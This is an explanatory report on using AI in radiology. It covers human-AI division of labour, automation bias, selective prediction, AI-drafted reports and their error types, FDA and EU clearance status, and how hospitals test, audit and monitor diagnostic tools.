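The best evidence comes from breast screening. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prospective study in which AI checked mammograms after two human readers had finished. If both readers had decided against recalling a woman but the AI flagged the images as suspicious, an arbitrator reviewed them. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and led to few extra recalls.

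Screening can also save time by replacing one of two human readers with AI, which emergency departments usually cannot do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated that this would cut total reader time by 32%, even with 60% more cases needing arbitration and each arbitration counted as five ordinary readings. An emergency head CT usually has only one reader at the time of treatment, so adding AI would not remove a reading and would create disagreements between the reader and the AI.

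### Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal

In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed that radiologists and AI do separate parts of the work. They argued that people combine the two badly. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article by the Radiological Society of North America. The editorial sets out three models.

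- **AI first.** Software prepares the case, for example by collecting the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist interprets the images.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the images, and AI does what follows, such as condensing the findings into a short conclusion.
- **Case allocation.** AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

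Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation. In their view, AI can clear normal scans, or the choice of reader can depend on the patient's risk or the scan's complexity. They concede that software must become much better at handling clinical context before the AI-first model can spread.

As defined, the AI-first and doctor-first models leave the images entirely to the radiologist. This avoids automation bias in the reading itself, but the AI cannot catch a bleed that the radiologist overlooks. However, in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar suggests that a trauma centre could use the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight. If the software interprets the images and the radiologist then sees its result, this is hard to distinguish from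 showing the radiologist the AI's output from the start.

Rajpurkar co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He also co-wrote the paper on the Agarwal experiment, which supports his view that radiologists are poor at combining AI output with their own reading. He told Radiology Today that the evidence on bias comes from fairly narrow tools, and that results might differ for systems that can detect many conditions at once, like his company's. If they did, the case for separating the roles would be weaker.

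### Telling easy scans from hard ones

Case allocation depends on knowing which scans the AI will get right before a radiologist looks at them. Software usually estimates this from the AI's confidence, but a tool can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Rainey and colleagues' fracture tool did.

Published figures suggest that software can pick out some of the easy normal chest X-rays. *Beyond autonomy* (Durak, Medetalibeyoglu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that argues against full autonomy, cites figures showing that ChestLink reached 99.9% sensitivity while reporting 36.4% of normal X-rays by itself. If the tool performed equally well in an emergency department where 40% of chest X-rays are abnormal, it would handle 218 of every 1,000 X-rays alone and wrongly clear one abnormal X-ray in every 2,500 examinations.

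The safety record is good, but the saving is modest. Radiologists would still read nearly two-thirds of the normal X-rays, because the software could not separate them safely enough from the abnormal ones. They would probably save less than 22% of their reading time, since X-rays that are easy for software are presumably quick for people too. An X-ray that is easy to read for one finding may also be hard to read for another.

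A hospital can instead have AI act as the second reader and ask another person to read the case only when the AI disagrees with the first. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation of this method on more than 280,000 mammograms. Screening performance did not decline, and the number of second human readings fell by as much as 87%. The method doesn't require predicting which cases are easy, but a person must still read every one.

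Rajpurkar has also suggested using the clinician's confidence to decide when to show AI output. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarise a talk in which he presented a model that does this by considering both the clinician's confidence and the AI's. When the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, errors fell by 10 percentage points. This rule could spare readers a lot of unhelpful output, but it would not catch the most worrying kind of miss, because a radiologist who overlooks a bleed is often quite sure that the scan is normal.

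### Withholding output that may be wrong

In selective prediction, software hides some of its output and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that a clinician who gets no output decides as if there were no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The task was to make treatment decisions rather than to read images. Each clinician worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and decided whether to treat each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any number of the three, or none.

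The clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the other six cases, 125 clinicians saw an AI score for every disease. The remaining 134 saw only some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the experiment did not test whether an AI tool can detect when its predictions are uncertain. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with some correct ones that made up about 11% of the total withheld. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would miss some errors. The main results cover only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

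| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without having the disease | Had the disease but went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five of those points. The gain came from fewer unnecessary treatments, presumably because clinicians have less reason to treat when they never see a wrong prediction of "likely". The rate of missed treatment was still as high as when wrong predictions were shown, and 11 points higher than with no AI.

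Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the misses. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The diseases whose scores remained on screen may also have come to mind more easily. Experience might help, since missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only two among those who had. But the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

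The size of these effects is uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference. The columns also come from separate statistical models and do not fit together exactly. With error rates of 41% and 42%, accuracy should be 58% or 59%, but it is listed as 55%.

The result may apply more to some head CT tools than to others. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, on a wildlife conservation task, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. In that experiment, deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. A tool that checks only for haemorrhage works similarly, because the reader sees no AI output when it withholds its answer. A tool that also checks for fractures and swelling might withhold only its answer on haemorrhage, and a tired reader could take the missing answer to mean that there is none.

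### Confidence scores and highlighted regions

A tool can also show doubtful output with a measure of how doubtful it is, but the same number means different things in different products. A score of 55% would be positive in the respiratory failure study, where the researchers set the threshold at 50. It would be negative for the veterinary tool, which flagged findings only from 60%. The fracture tool at Vestre Viken would label it "doubtful". In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, readers saw a red outline with an uncalibrated probability.

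There is some evidence that a model's confidence is informative. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a South Korean study in which ten readers received diagnostic suggestions and written reasons from language models. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions. Easy cases would produce both, so the association does not show that displaying confidence improved readers' judgement. Well-written reasons persuaded readers to accept correct advice but may also have led them to rely on wrong advice. Expertise seemed to offer some protection.

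Unlike a percentage, a highlighted region shows the reader where to check. But Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, found that different kinds of explanation affected physicians reading chest X-rays differently. A hospital therefore cannot assume that results obtained with a red outline will hold for a heat map, especially since many heat maps locate disease poorly.

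### When the pair beats the better partner

Most studies compare clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't, but complementarity also requires the pair to beat the AI alone.

The meta-analyses mostly do not settle whether a clinician working with AI performs better than AI alone. Singh and colleagues found that sensitivity for lung nodules was 39% higher in relative terms when clinicians used AI (95% confidence interval 8% to 79%), but they did not compare the pair with AI alone. Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more of them with AI. The 2024 meta-analysis that reported faster reading also found a 12% relative gain in sensitivity, but this does not show that the pair outperformed AI alone.

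Some studies report that clinicians and AI perform better together than either does alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* cites one such study, by Leibig and colleagues in 2022, which combined the strengths of radiologists and AI in breast screening. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, from 2021, found the same benefit when good rules were used to combine human and AI readings, though it presents this as a first, informal confirmation. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, a framework paper from February 2026, describes a growing body of evidence that pairs can outperform either partner.

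Other results point the other way, including the Agarwal experiment and the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it.

These findings are compatible if complementarity requires the partners to make different mistakes and something to pick the right answer when they disagree. In breast screening, an arbitrator or a fixed rule can do this. A lone radiologist has to judge between the software's reading and his or her own, which is much harder when the AI is the better reader. Even a successful pair can miss cancers that two humans find. In the study that replaced a human screening reader with AI, the cancer detection rate rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 at sites that arbitrate every recall, but the human and AI together missed 40 cancers that two humans had found.

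### A head CT service by day and by night

Suppose a teaching hospital uses the haemorrhage tool from the earlier examples, and 10% of its head CTs show a bleed. During the day, several radiologists share the queue and a trainee reads beside a senior colleague. Most scans wait only a few minutes, so the department loses little by hiding the AI output until the trainee has recorded "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure".

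The veterinary experiment suggests that the trainee will then rarely reconsider, so the department can send every mismatch to the senior radiologist, whatever the trainee thinks after seeing the output. If the trainee reads as well as the radiologist in the example of the signed report, and finds 60% of the bleeds the tool misses, about one scan in 15 would go to the senior radiologist, and probably more with a real trainee.

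When the woman who fell arrives at half past two in the morning, the trainee is alone and 20 scans may be waiting. The triage flag has to appear early, but the software can hide its outline of the suspected bleed until the trainee has recorded an answer. A trainee who has seen only the flag knows that a bleed is likely but not where it is, and so still has to search the whole brain.

If the trainee then tries to sign a flagged scan as normal, the system holds the report, shows the outline and prompts the trainee to look again. If the trainee still disagrees with the flag, they phone the senior radiologist. On a night with 20 head CTs, the hold would interrupt the trainee about once, usually for a false alarm. With the reading accuracy assumed above, the flag and the hold together would catch about one otherwise missed bleed every eight nights.

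None of this helps if the tool leaves the woman's scan unflagged and the trainee also misses the bleed, because their readings then match. The department should therefore avoid displaying a reassuring "negative" label at night. If the tool rejects a scan or gives no answer, the screen should show that nobody has yet checked it for blood. The morning review could start with unflagged scans from patients who take blood thinners.

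The hospital should not let the tool clear head CTs by itself at any hour. With these figures, one in 87 unflagged patients has a bleed. A radiologist is available during the day anyway. At night, when the saving would be greatest, a patient with a missed bleed might go home before anyone looked at the images.

A limited version of the AI-first model might help more at night. The woman's order listed the fall but not her blood thinner. Software that searched her record could show the drug's name next to the images, and the trainee could verify it in seconds by opening the woman's medication list.

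## Reports drafted by AI and edited by radiologists

AI software can draft a radiology report, which a radiologist then corrects and signs. A human is still in the loop, because no report reaches the emergency doctor without a signature. But the radiologist has to check a page of sentences, rather than the single flag or mark that a triage or detection tool would produce.

### From image to draft

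Most tools that draft reports from images use a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. An image encoder turns the scan into numbers that represent its visual features. *Clinical AI in Radiology* explains that a projection module then converts these numbers into the form a language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted image along with text such as the reason for the scan. It writes the report one word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation at each step.

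*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Northwestern University's hospital system built for all its plain X-rays. The model takes the new images and one earlier examination, along with text giving the procedure, the reason for the examination, the time since the earlier one and the name of the radiologist who will read the new images, presumably so that the draft matches that radiologist's style. It produces the draft in about three seconds.

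Models that draft radiology reports learn from past reports, so they pick up what reports usually contain as well as what images show. Many reports compare a scan with an earlier one, so a model may write "unchanged" about a patient who has never had a scan before. *Clinical AI in Radiology* notes that most drafting models handle chest X-rays, because researchers have large collections of chest X-rays paired with reports. There has been less work on CT.

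Some products separate image analysis from writing. HOPPR's Presto collects findings from other AI models and inserts them into the radiologist's own template, according to *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). This separation should make invented findings easier to trace, but a finding that none of the models can detect will not appear in the draft.

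### Checking sentences instead of a flag

Suppose the woman's CT shows a thin bleed on the right side of her brain. The draft could be wrong in several ways, and each requires a different check.

| Error | Sentence in the draft | What the radiologist has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted finding | "No intracranial haemorrhage" | Find the bleed without a prompt |
| Invented finding | "Fracture of the left temporal bone" | Look at the named bone and reject the finding |
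| Wrong side | "Thin haemorrhage on the left" | Notice one wrong word in a sentence that is otherwise right |
| Comparison never made | "Unchanged since the previous scan" | Find out whether there was a previous scan, and open it |

Many radiologists already edit prefilled text, starting from a template that describes a normal scan and adding any abnormal findings themselves. An AI draft can already include abnormal findings, and a correct one may make the rest of the draft look more trustworthy than it is. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

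A draft also gives the radiologist many claims to check. If it contains 12 statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 215 of every 1,000 drafts contain at least one error. A radiologist who corrects 80% of the wrong statements still signs about 47 reports per 1,000 with an error, and one who corrects 95% signs about 12. Reports that radiologists write unaided also contain mistakes, so the fair comparison is with the error rate of those reports.

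Even readers who are looking for errors may not mark them all. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists examined reports in which researchers had planted errors. They logged an average of 4.2 errors in reports that contained five to seven planted errors. The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant, so a raw count of errors can exaggerate the danger.

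Omissions are common in some real drafts. SimonMed (2026), a US chain of outpatient imaging centres, reports that a chest X-ray drafting model initially detected 62.6% of lung nodules. After the company tuned the model on its own patients' images, detection rose to 80.8%, which would still leave about one nodule in five out of the drafts.

### The Northwestern deployment

The Northwestern study is the most informative account of drafting in routine care. Huang and colleagues compared two sets of 11,980 X-ray reports by the same radiologists. The radiologists wrote one set using the model's drafts between November 2023 and April 2024, and the other before they first used the model. About four in five reports were for chest X-rays.

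Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 15.5%, though the true saving could be as little as about 8 seconds or as much as about 51. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change over the same period, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not randomise the X-rays, and radiologists chose when to use the draft by selecting a template, so they may have used it more often for simple cases.

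In a typical chest X-ray report, the radiologists added, removed or replaced about 31 words for every 100 in the AI draft. For other X-rays, the figure was 63. Some of these edits were probably stylistic.

Reviewers rated 800 reports, 400 from before the model was introduced and 400 written with it, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, text quality, or how often reports left something out or included something extraneous. They agreed unanimously on accuracy for only 61% of the reports. The sample could also be too small to detect a small rise in serious errors. If such errors rose from 1% to 2% of reports, the expected number in a group of 400 would go from four to eight.

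Radiologists later issued corrections (addenda) to 16 (0.13%) of the reports written before the model was in use and 17 (0.14%) of those written with it. The true correction rate with the model could plausibly be anywhere from roughly half the earlier rate to double it. The counts also include only mistakes that somebody noticed. The study had no planted errors, so it can't show how often a radiologist would let a wrong sentence through. The institution that built the model also ran the evaluation.

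The researchers also tested whether the drafts could be used to flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. They ran the software on real scans in shadow mode, with its output hidden from clinicians, and a program searched the draft text for the finding. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the study's criteria. In most of the other nine, the radiologist had called the collapse small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant collapse. A radiologist editing those drafts would have had to reverse that statement.

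The flags could also have helped some patients. One patient with a large collapsed lung went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called them back six hours later. The program's flags were typically available within 24 seconds.

### Planted errors and developers' studies

In a 2024 pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues asked one radiologist and two residents to report 20 chest CTs, starting from either a normal template or a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 produced the drafts from the original reports, and the researchers had it insert one to three errors in half of them. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the drafts. The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could be due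 to chance.

Only about 15 of the 30 reports that started from drafts used a draft with planted errors. Those drafts contained at least 15 errors, but the 30 finished reports had about eight significant errors of any kind. The readers therefore probably corrected many of the planted errors, unless most were too minor to count. The other drafts came from real reports with no errors added, which may have helped readers more than genuine AI drafts would. The platform also highlighted every abnormal finding, which drew attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones. Several of the researchers, including Pranav Rajpurkar, work for a2z Radiology AI, which now sells a drafting tool in Europe.

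*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* tests Janus-Pro-CXR, a model that drafts radiology reports. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited the model's draft and another wrote a report without it. The edited reports scored higher for quality (4.36 vs. 4.12) and for agreement with expert reviewers (4.30 vs. 4.14). A senior radiologist then revised the reports before they were used in care, so the scores don't show whether patients received better final reports.

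The largest claims come from a company press release. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes an internal study that compared drafts from the company's Cognita models with radiologists' original reports on 237,905 past CTs and X-rays. Expert panels, who did not know the source of each finding, confirmed extra findings in the drafts for all 50 conditions tested. The gain in detection was 73.4% for fractures visible on head CT, including skull and facial fractures.

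That percentage includes only findings the AI added, so it doesn't show how many it missed. For example, if radiologists had reported 100 fractures, the drafts might contain 73 more but leave out 40 of the original 100. A radiologist who relied on such a draft could miss findings they would have caught unaided. The company also says significant errors were no more common in the drafts than in the original reports, but describes those data as preliminary.

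Developers report widely varying time savings. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), another company release, cites a pilot in which drafts cut reporting time by almost half. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a similar saving in a chest X-ray study whose corresponding author worked for the developer. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported how long they had spent on CTs with and without its model.

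| Source | Time without drafts | Time with drafts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, X-rays in routine care | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 16% |
| Acosta and colleagues, chest CT | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | 24% |
| *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, chest X-rays | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 42% |
| *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* | Not given | Not given | 49% |
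| *NV-Reason-CT*, CT, as reported by the radiologists | 26.3 minutes | 13.1 minutes | 50% |

The time saving was smallest in the study of ordinary hospital work. An emergency department should probably plan for a saving closer to that one, especially since drafts don't reduce the time spent on interruptions and phone calls.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent studies mostly evaluate unedited AI drafts. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (2026) ran RadVLM, another research group's model, on 3,000 public chest X-ray examinations. The drafts' findings scored 0.251 on RadGraph F1, which measures how well the findings and the relations between them match a reference report, with 1 being a perfect match. Two competent radiologists' reports would not score 1 against each other, because they would mention different minor details, but a score this low suggests that RadVLM's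 drafts would need a lot of correction.

Human ratings of AI reports can look much better than automated scores. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Missed findings affected 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. The model in that study may have been better than RadVLM, and the raters may have accepted differences that lower an automated score.

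Neither result shows how accurate a report is once a radiologist has edited the draft. Measuring this requires an independent trial with real drafts, known errors and enough readers, preferably working at the pace of an emergency department.

### Safeguards

A department can withhold the draft until the radiologist has looked at the scan. The radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* looked at the scan first, then copied or edited the AI report. They still reported large time savings, which suggests that much of a draft's benefit comes from reducing typing rather than time spent searching the scan. They also reported that the AI had found nothing they had missed. Both results were self-reported, and the study did not test diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists who have already made up their minds might also dismiss a correct sentence in the draft, as in the veterinary experiment on reading order.

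Software can mark sentences that seem unsupported. The best evidence for this comes from an easier task. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) used a language model to rearrange existing reports into templates, without looking at any images. Residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. All 11 were among the 30% of reports whose wording was least similar to the original, so a reviewer could have found them by checking only those reports.

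This method needs a trustworthy original text, which doesn't exist when a model drafts directly from a scan. It is also less useful for finding omissions, because missing text can't be marked. Among the least similar reports in that study, the main error was incomplete transcription in 63 of 100 and invention in four.

Language software can also look for errors within the text. *RadCLARE* describes a tool for detecting mistakes such as confusing left with right or using the wrong unit. Such a tool could catch a report that places the woman's bleed on the right in one paragraph and on the left in the next. A report that consistently names the wrong side would presumably pass unless the software also had access to the images.

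A hospital can compare each AI draft with the signed report, and Northwestern's system stores both. Staff can then find the model's weak points by looking at which sentences radiologists keep correcting. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) similarly used GPT-4o to compare breast imaging drafts written by residents with the final versions by senior radiologists.

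Like an accepted flag, an unedited draft may be correct or may contain an error that the radiologist missed, so a department would again need a second radiologist to reread a random sample of scans. The sample should include scans that the draft describes as normal, because the draft may have omitted a finding.

### Which drafting tools have clearance

Hospitals in the European Union can buy at least one certified product. a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that a2z-Drafter had received certification under the EU's medical device rules for adult CTs of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It detects 182 findings, and the hospital's reporting system can turn its list of findings into draft text. The company says the product is neither cleared nor commercially available in the United States.

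No tool that drafts whole reports from images has confirmed FDA clearance. Several developers have a breakthrough device designation, which speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale.

| Tool | Scans | US status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita's chest X-ray model | Chest X-rays | Breakthrough designation in March, in use under a research protocol |
| Cognita's other models | CT and other X-rays | Investigational, in use under a research protocol |
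| Aidoc's First Read | Chest X-rays | Breakthrough designation in June |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Not specified in the announcement | Breakthrough designation in November, investigational use only |
| a2z-Drafter | CT | Not cleared or on sale |

Aidoc (2026) announced the designation for First Read. A company's other clearances don't extend to its drafting tool, and a clearance for detection doesn't cover drafting. For instance, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's software, which is built on a foundation model, to detect and locate suspected abnormalities. Natoe AI (2026) advertises a US teleradiology service with "FDA-cleared" AI drafts but doesn't name a cleared product in its sponsored press release. The claim might refer to a detection tool whose findings are inserted into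 a report template.

Drafting tools are being used in patient care without clearance. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*, the uncleared Cognita models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, at an average of more than 37,000 a day. Radiologists review, edit and sign these drafts under a research protocol. The 100,000 daily reports in the title also include reports in which the software only organises what the radiologist dictates.

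The American College of Radiology treats AI models that draft reports as outside current FDA regulation. This probably means that the FDA has not yet authorised them, since it is giving several of them priority as medical devices. The College warns of unpredictable performance, limited clinical validation and unclear malpractice liability.

The College recommends extra oversight for these models. Besides compliance with the practice's own governance rules, this may include review by an institutional review board (the committee that protects people in research), more resources for monitoring the models after introduction, and extra review by legal, compliance and privacy staff. Northwestern's study had approval from such a board, which waived patients' consent because it judged the data collection to pose minimal risk. The College's recommendations do not bind hospitals, so the amount of extra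 checking behind a drafted head CT report can differ between departments.

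## Local testing and monitoring in the hospital

Departments would differ less if each hospital took every AI tool through the same steps, from the first request to the day it stops using the tool. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) describe such steps in the ACR-SIIM practice parameter, which the ACR's council approved in May 2026. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists published guidance in March 2026 that covers only tools already in use, but gives more detail on how to measure whether a tool still works.

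### From a request to an acceptance test

Under the ACR-SIIM parameter, a radiologist who wants the teaching hospital to buy the haemorrhage tool from the earlier examples would become its clinical champion and present it to an AI governance group. This group oversees each tool from selection to withdrawal. The champion should not be a member of the group, because the person who most wants a tool is probably a poor judge of whether it has passed its tests. The manufacturer should also stay out of discussions about its own product.

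At least one member of the group should be a qualified end-user. This person must be licensed, able to interpret the images without the AI, and trained in the tool, including how to judge whether its output is valid. The College recommends that only people who can judge the output use AI. A radiologist reading head CTs clearly meets the definition. The nurses and students who make the first reading of X-rays at Lillebaelt Hospital probably would not, yet inexperienced readers gain the most accuracy from fracture tools. A US department that applied the definition strictly would protect these readers from wrong output, which they are the least able to recognise, but would also deny them the gain in accuracy.

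Under this definition, a radiologist who became so deskilled that they could no longer find bleeds without the software would also no longer be a qualified end-user. The practice might never find out, because the College asks practices to log training but does not ask them to retest anyone's unaided reading.

The governance group also needs an inventory of every tool in use. Each entry should give the tool's software version, introduction date, intended purpose, local test results and the rules for which scans go to it, including whether it covers children. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required a simpler list for software that helps interpret X-rays and CTs. An inventory protects patients only if the night staff know what is in it. In the paediatric triage case, the radiographer assumed that the tool covered the child.

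Local experts then test the tool on the hospital's own scans. This is worth doing even for a tool with published results, because performance can fall on external data. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, cite research in which the performance of radiology tools fell by up to 24%. The American College of Radiology lets each practice choose its own pass mark but wants practices to agree on it before the test begins, because a department that already likes a tool could otherwise lower the mark afterwards.

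Choosing an accuracy threshold is easier than showing that a tool meets it. Suppose the hospital requires 90% sensitivity and the tool finds 45 of 50 haemorrhages. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. Even this imprecise estimate requires about 500 head CTs if 10% show a haemorrhage, and 2,500 if only 2% do. The College also wants thresholds for relevant groups of patients, where the numbers are smaller still. If five of the 50 patients have had recent brain surgery and the tool finds four of their bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in such patients runs from 38% to 96%. The department might exclude those patients at first, or use the tool on them while treating its accuracy as unknown.

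### Shadow mode and limited release

Hospitals can run the acceptance test on stored scans, in what the College calls a "sandbox" with no connection to the systems staff use for patient care. In shadow mode, the tool runs on scans as they arrive, with its output hidden. This also tests whether the right scans reach the tool and how quickly results come back. At Lillebaelt, a few weeks in shadow mode could have shown, before anyone relied on the results, that they took eight minutes on average.

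In shadow mode, the AI's output is hidden from radiologists, so their reports remain independent of it and comparing the two is fairer than at any later time. But if the tool correctly flags a collapsed lung that the radiologist has missed, the hospital holds information that could help the patient, but nobody is looking at it. The Royal College's audit protocol sets no deadline for reviewing such mismatches. A department could reasonably have a radiologist review them every day, so that it can call patients back while treatment still helps.

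Shadow mode doesn't show how clinicians respond to a tool's output, so it cannot detect automation bias or automation neglect. A limited release can begin to detect them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, introduces the imaging tools it builds itself. Staff first check that a tool receives the correct images and that its results arrive in time. Volunteer radiologists then use it in their normal work while researchers study how well it performs. If it appears safe and useful, the clinic typically releases it to everyone at one site before extending it to others.

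*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes a similar sequence but adds an assessment of the tool's value that continues through every phase. This is sensible because a triage tool can pass every accuracy test and still save no time in a department with a short queue.

### People, process and product

The Royal College recommends that once a tool is in general use, departments monitor three areas, which it calls people, process and product. It wants one named person to be responsible and to report regularly to the clinical director.

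| Area | What the department checks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whether everyone uses the tool as intended | A new user at the Mayo Clinic recorded decisions on the wrong tool's results |
| Process | Whether all relevant scans reach the tool and results return promptly | A changed label on MRI scans stopped them reaching a Mayo tool |
| Product | Whether the tool detects findings accurately | A breast-screening tool began to flag nearly half of all examinations |

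The Mayo examples come from 17 in-house tools that mostly process images or outline organs. None is an emergency triage tool, but the process failure could easily happen to a triage tool too. Staff noticed the failure because they received weekly counts of each tool's runs, and the count for one tool had fallen to zero.

A triage tool that stops receiving scans produces no flags, which looks the same as a quiet night. With 20 head CTs a night, the haemorrhage tool flags nothing on about one night in 18 at 10% prevalence and one night in four at 2%, even when it is working. Radiologists therefore can't reliably detect the failure from missing flags. A count of analysed scans would reveal it the same night, and is probably the cheapest useful form of monitoring.

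Monitoring how radiologists use AI is harder than monitoring the AI itself. The American College of Radiology says only that practices "may" track how often users override or modify results, to identify tools that perform badly or users who need training. As the embolism study showed, an override rate does not reveal whether the radiologist or the AI was right. A department would learn more by having a second radiologist reread a sample of flagged scans, including both overridden and accepted flags.

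Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, as estimated with a statistical model. In the paper's summary, the researchers interpret this rise as a sign of growing automation bias, but in the results section they acknowledge that the study cannot distinguish such bias from well-founded trust in the tools. Nobody had established which AI results were right. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

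### The pneumothorax audit

The Royal College describes an audit for monitoring the product itself, in this case a tool that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The department does the audit first in shadow mode, when clinicians cannot see the tool's output, and again once they can.

In the simple version, a reviewer checks the image and report for every X-ray that the AI flagged, which gives the positive predictive value. The reviewer also checks whether emergency doctors had recorded the pneumothorax in their notes before the report arrived, because a tool may help these doctors even if it adds nothing to the radiologist's report. This version cannot measure sensitivity, because the reviewer does not check the X-rays that the AI did not flag.

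In the fuller version, software searches the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares them with the AI's results. Expert radiologists settle the mismatches. The department can then calculate the usual measures of accuracy, along with the enhanced detection rate:

enhanced detection rate = extra true cases found by the AI ÷ all confirmed cases

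Suppose an audit in shadow mode covers 2,000 X-rays and confirms 60 pneumothoraces. The radiologist and the AI both found 48, the radiologist alone found six and the AI alone found six. The enhanced detection rate, the share found only by the AI, is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%, so the AI might add one finding for every 20 pneumothoraces or one for every five.

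Real figures may well be lower. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, ran a haemorrhage tool on 2,960 past head CTs at a German university hospital. Of 314 confirmed haemorrhages, 12 were missing from the radiologists' reports but found by the AI, an enhanced detection rate of 3.8% (interval 2.2% to 6.6%).

Both calculations have the same weakness. Experts review only the X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist disagree, so if both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts the X-ray as a correct negative. The next table shows the effect of ten such cases among the 2,000 X-rays, assuming that the AI also raised 48 false alarms.

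| Measure | Calculation | As the audit reports it | With ten shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sensitivity | True flags ÷ all cases | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% | 54 ÷ 70 = 77% |
| AI specificity | True negatives ÷ all without the disease | 1,892 ÷ 1,940 = 97.5% | 1,882 ÷ 1,930 = 97.5% |
| Positive predictive value | True flags ÷ all flags | 54 ÷ 102 = 53% | 54 ÷ 102 = 53% |
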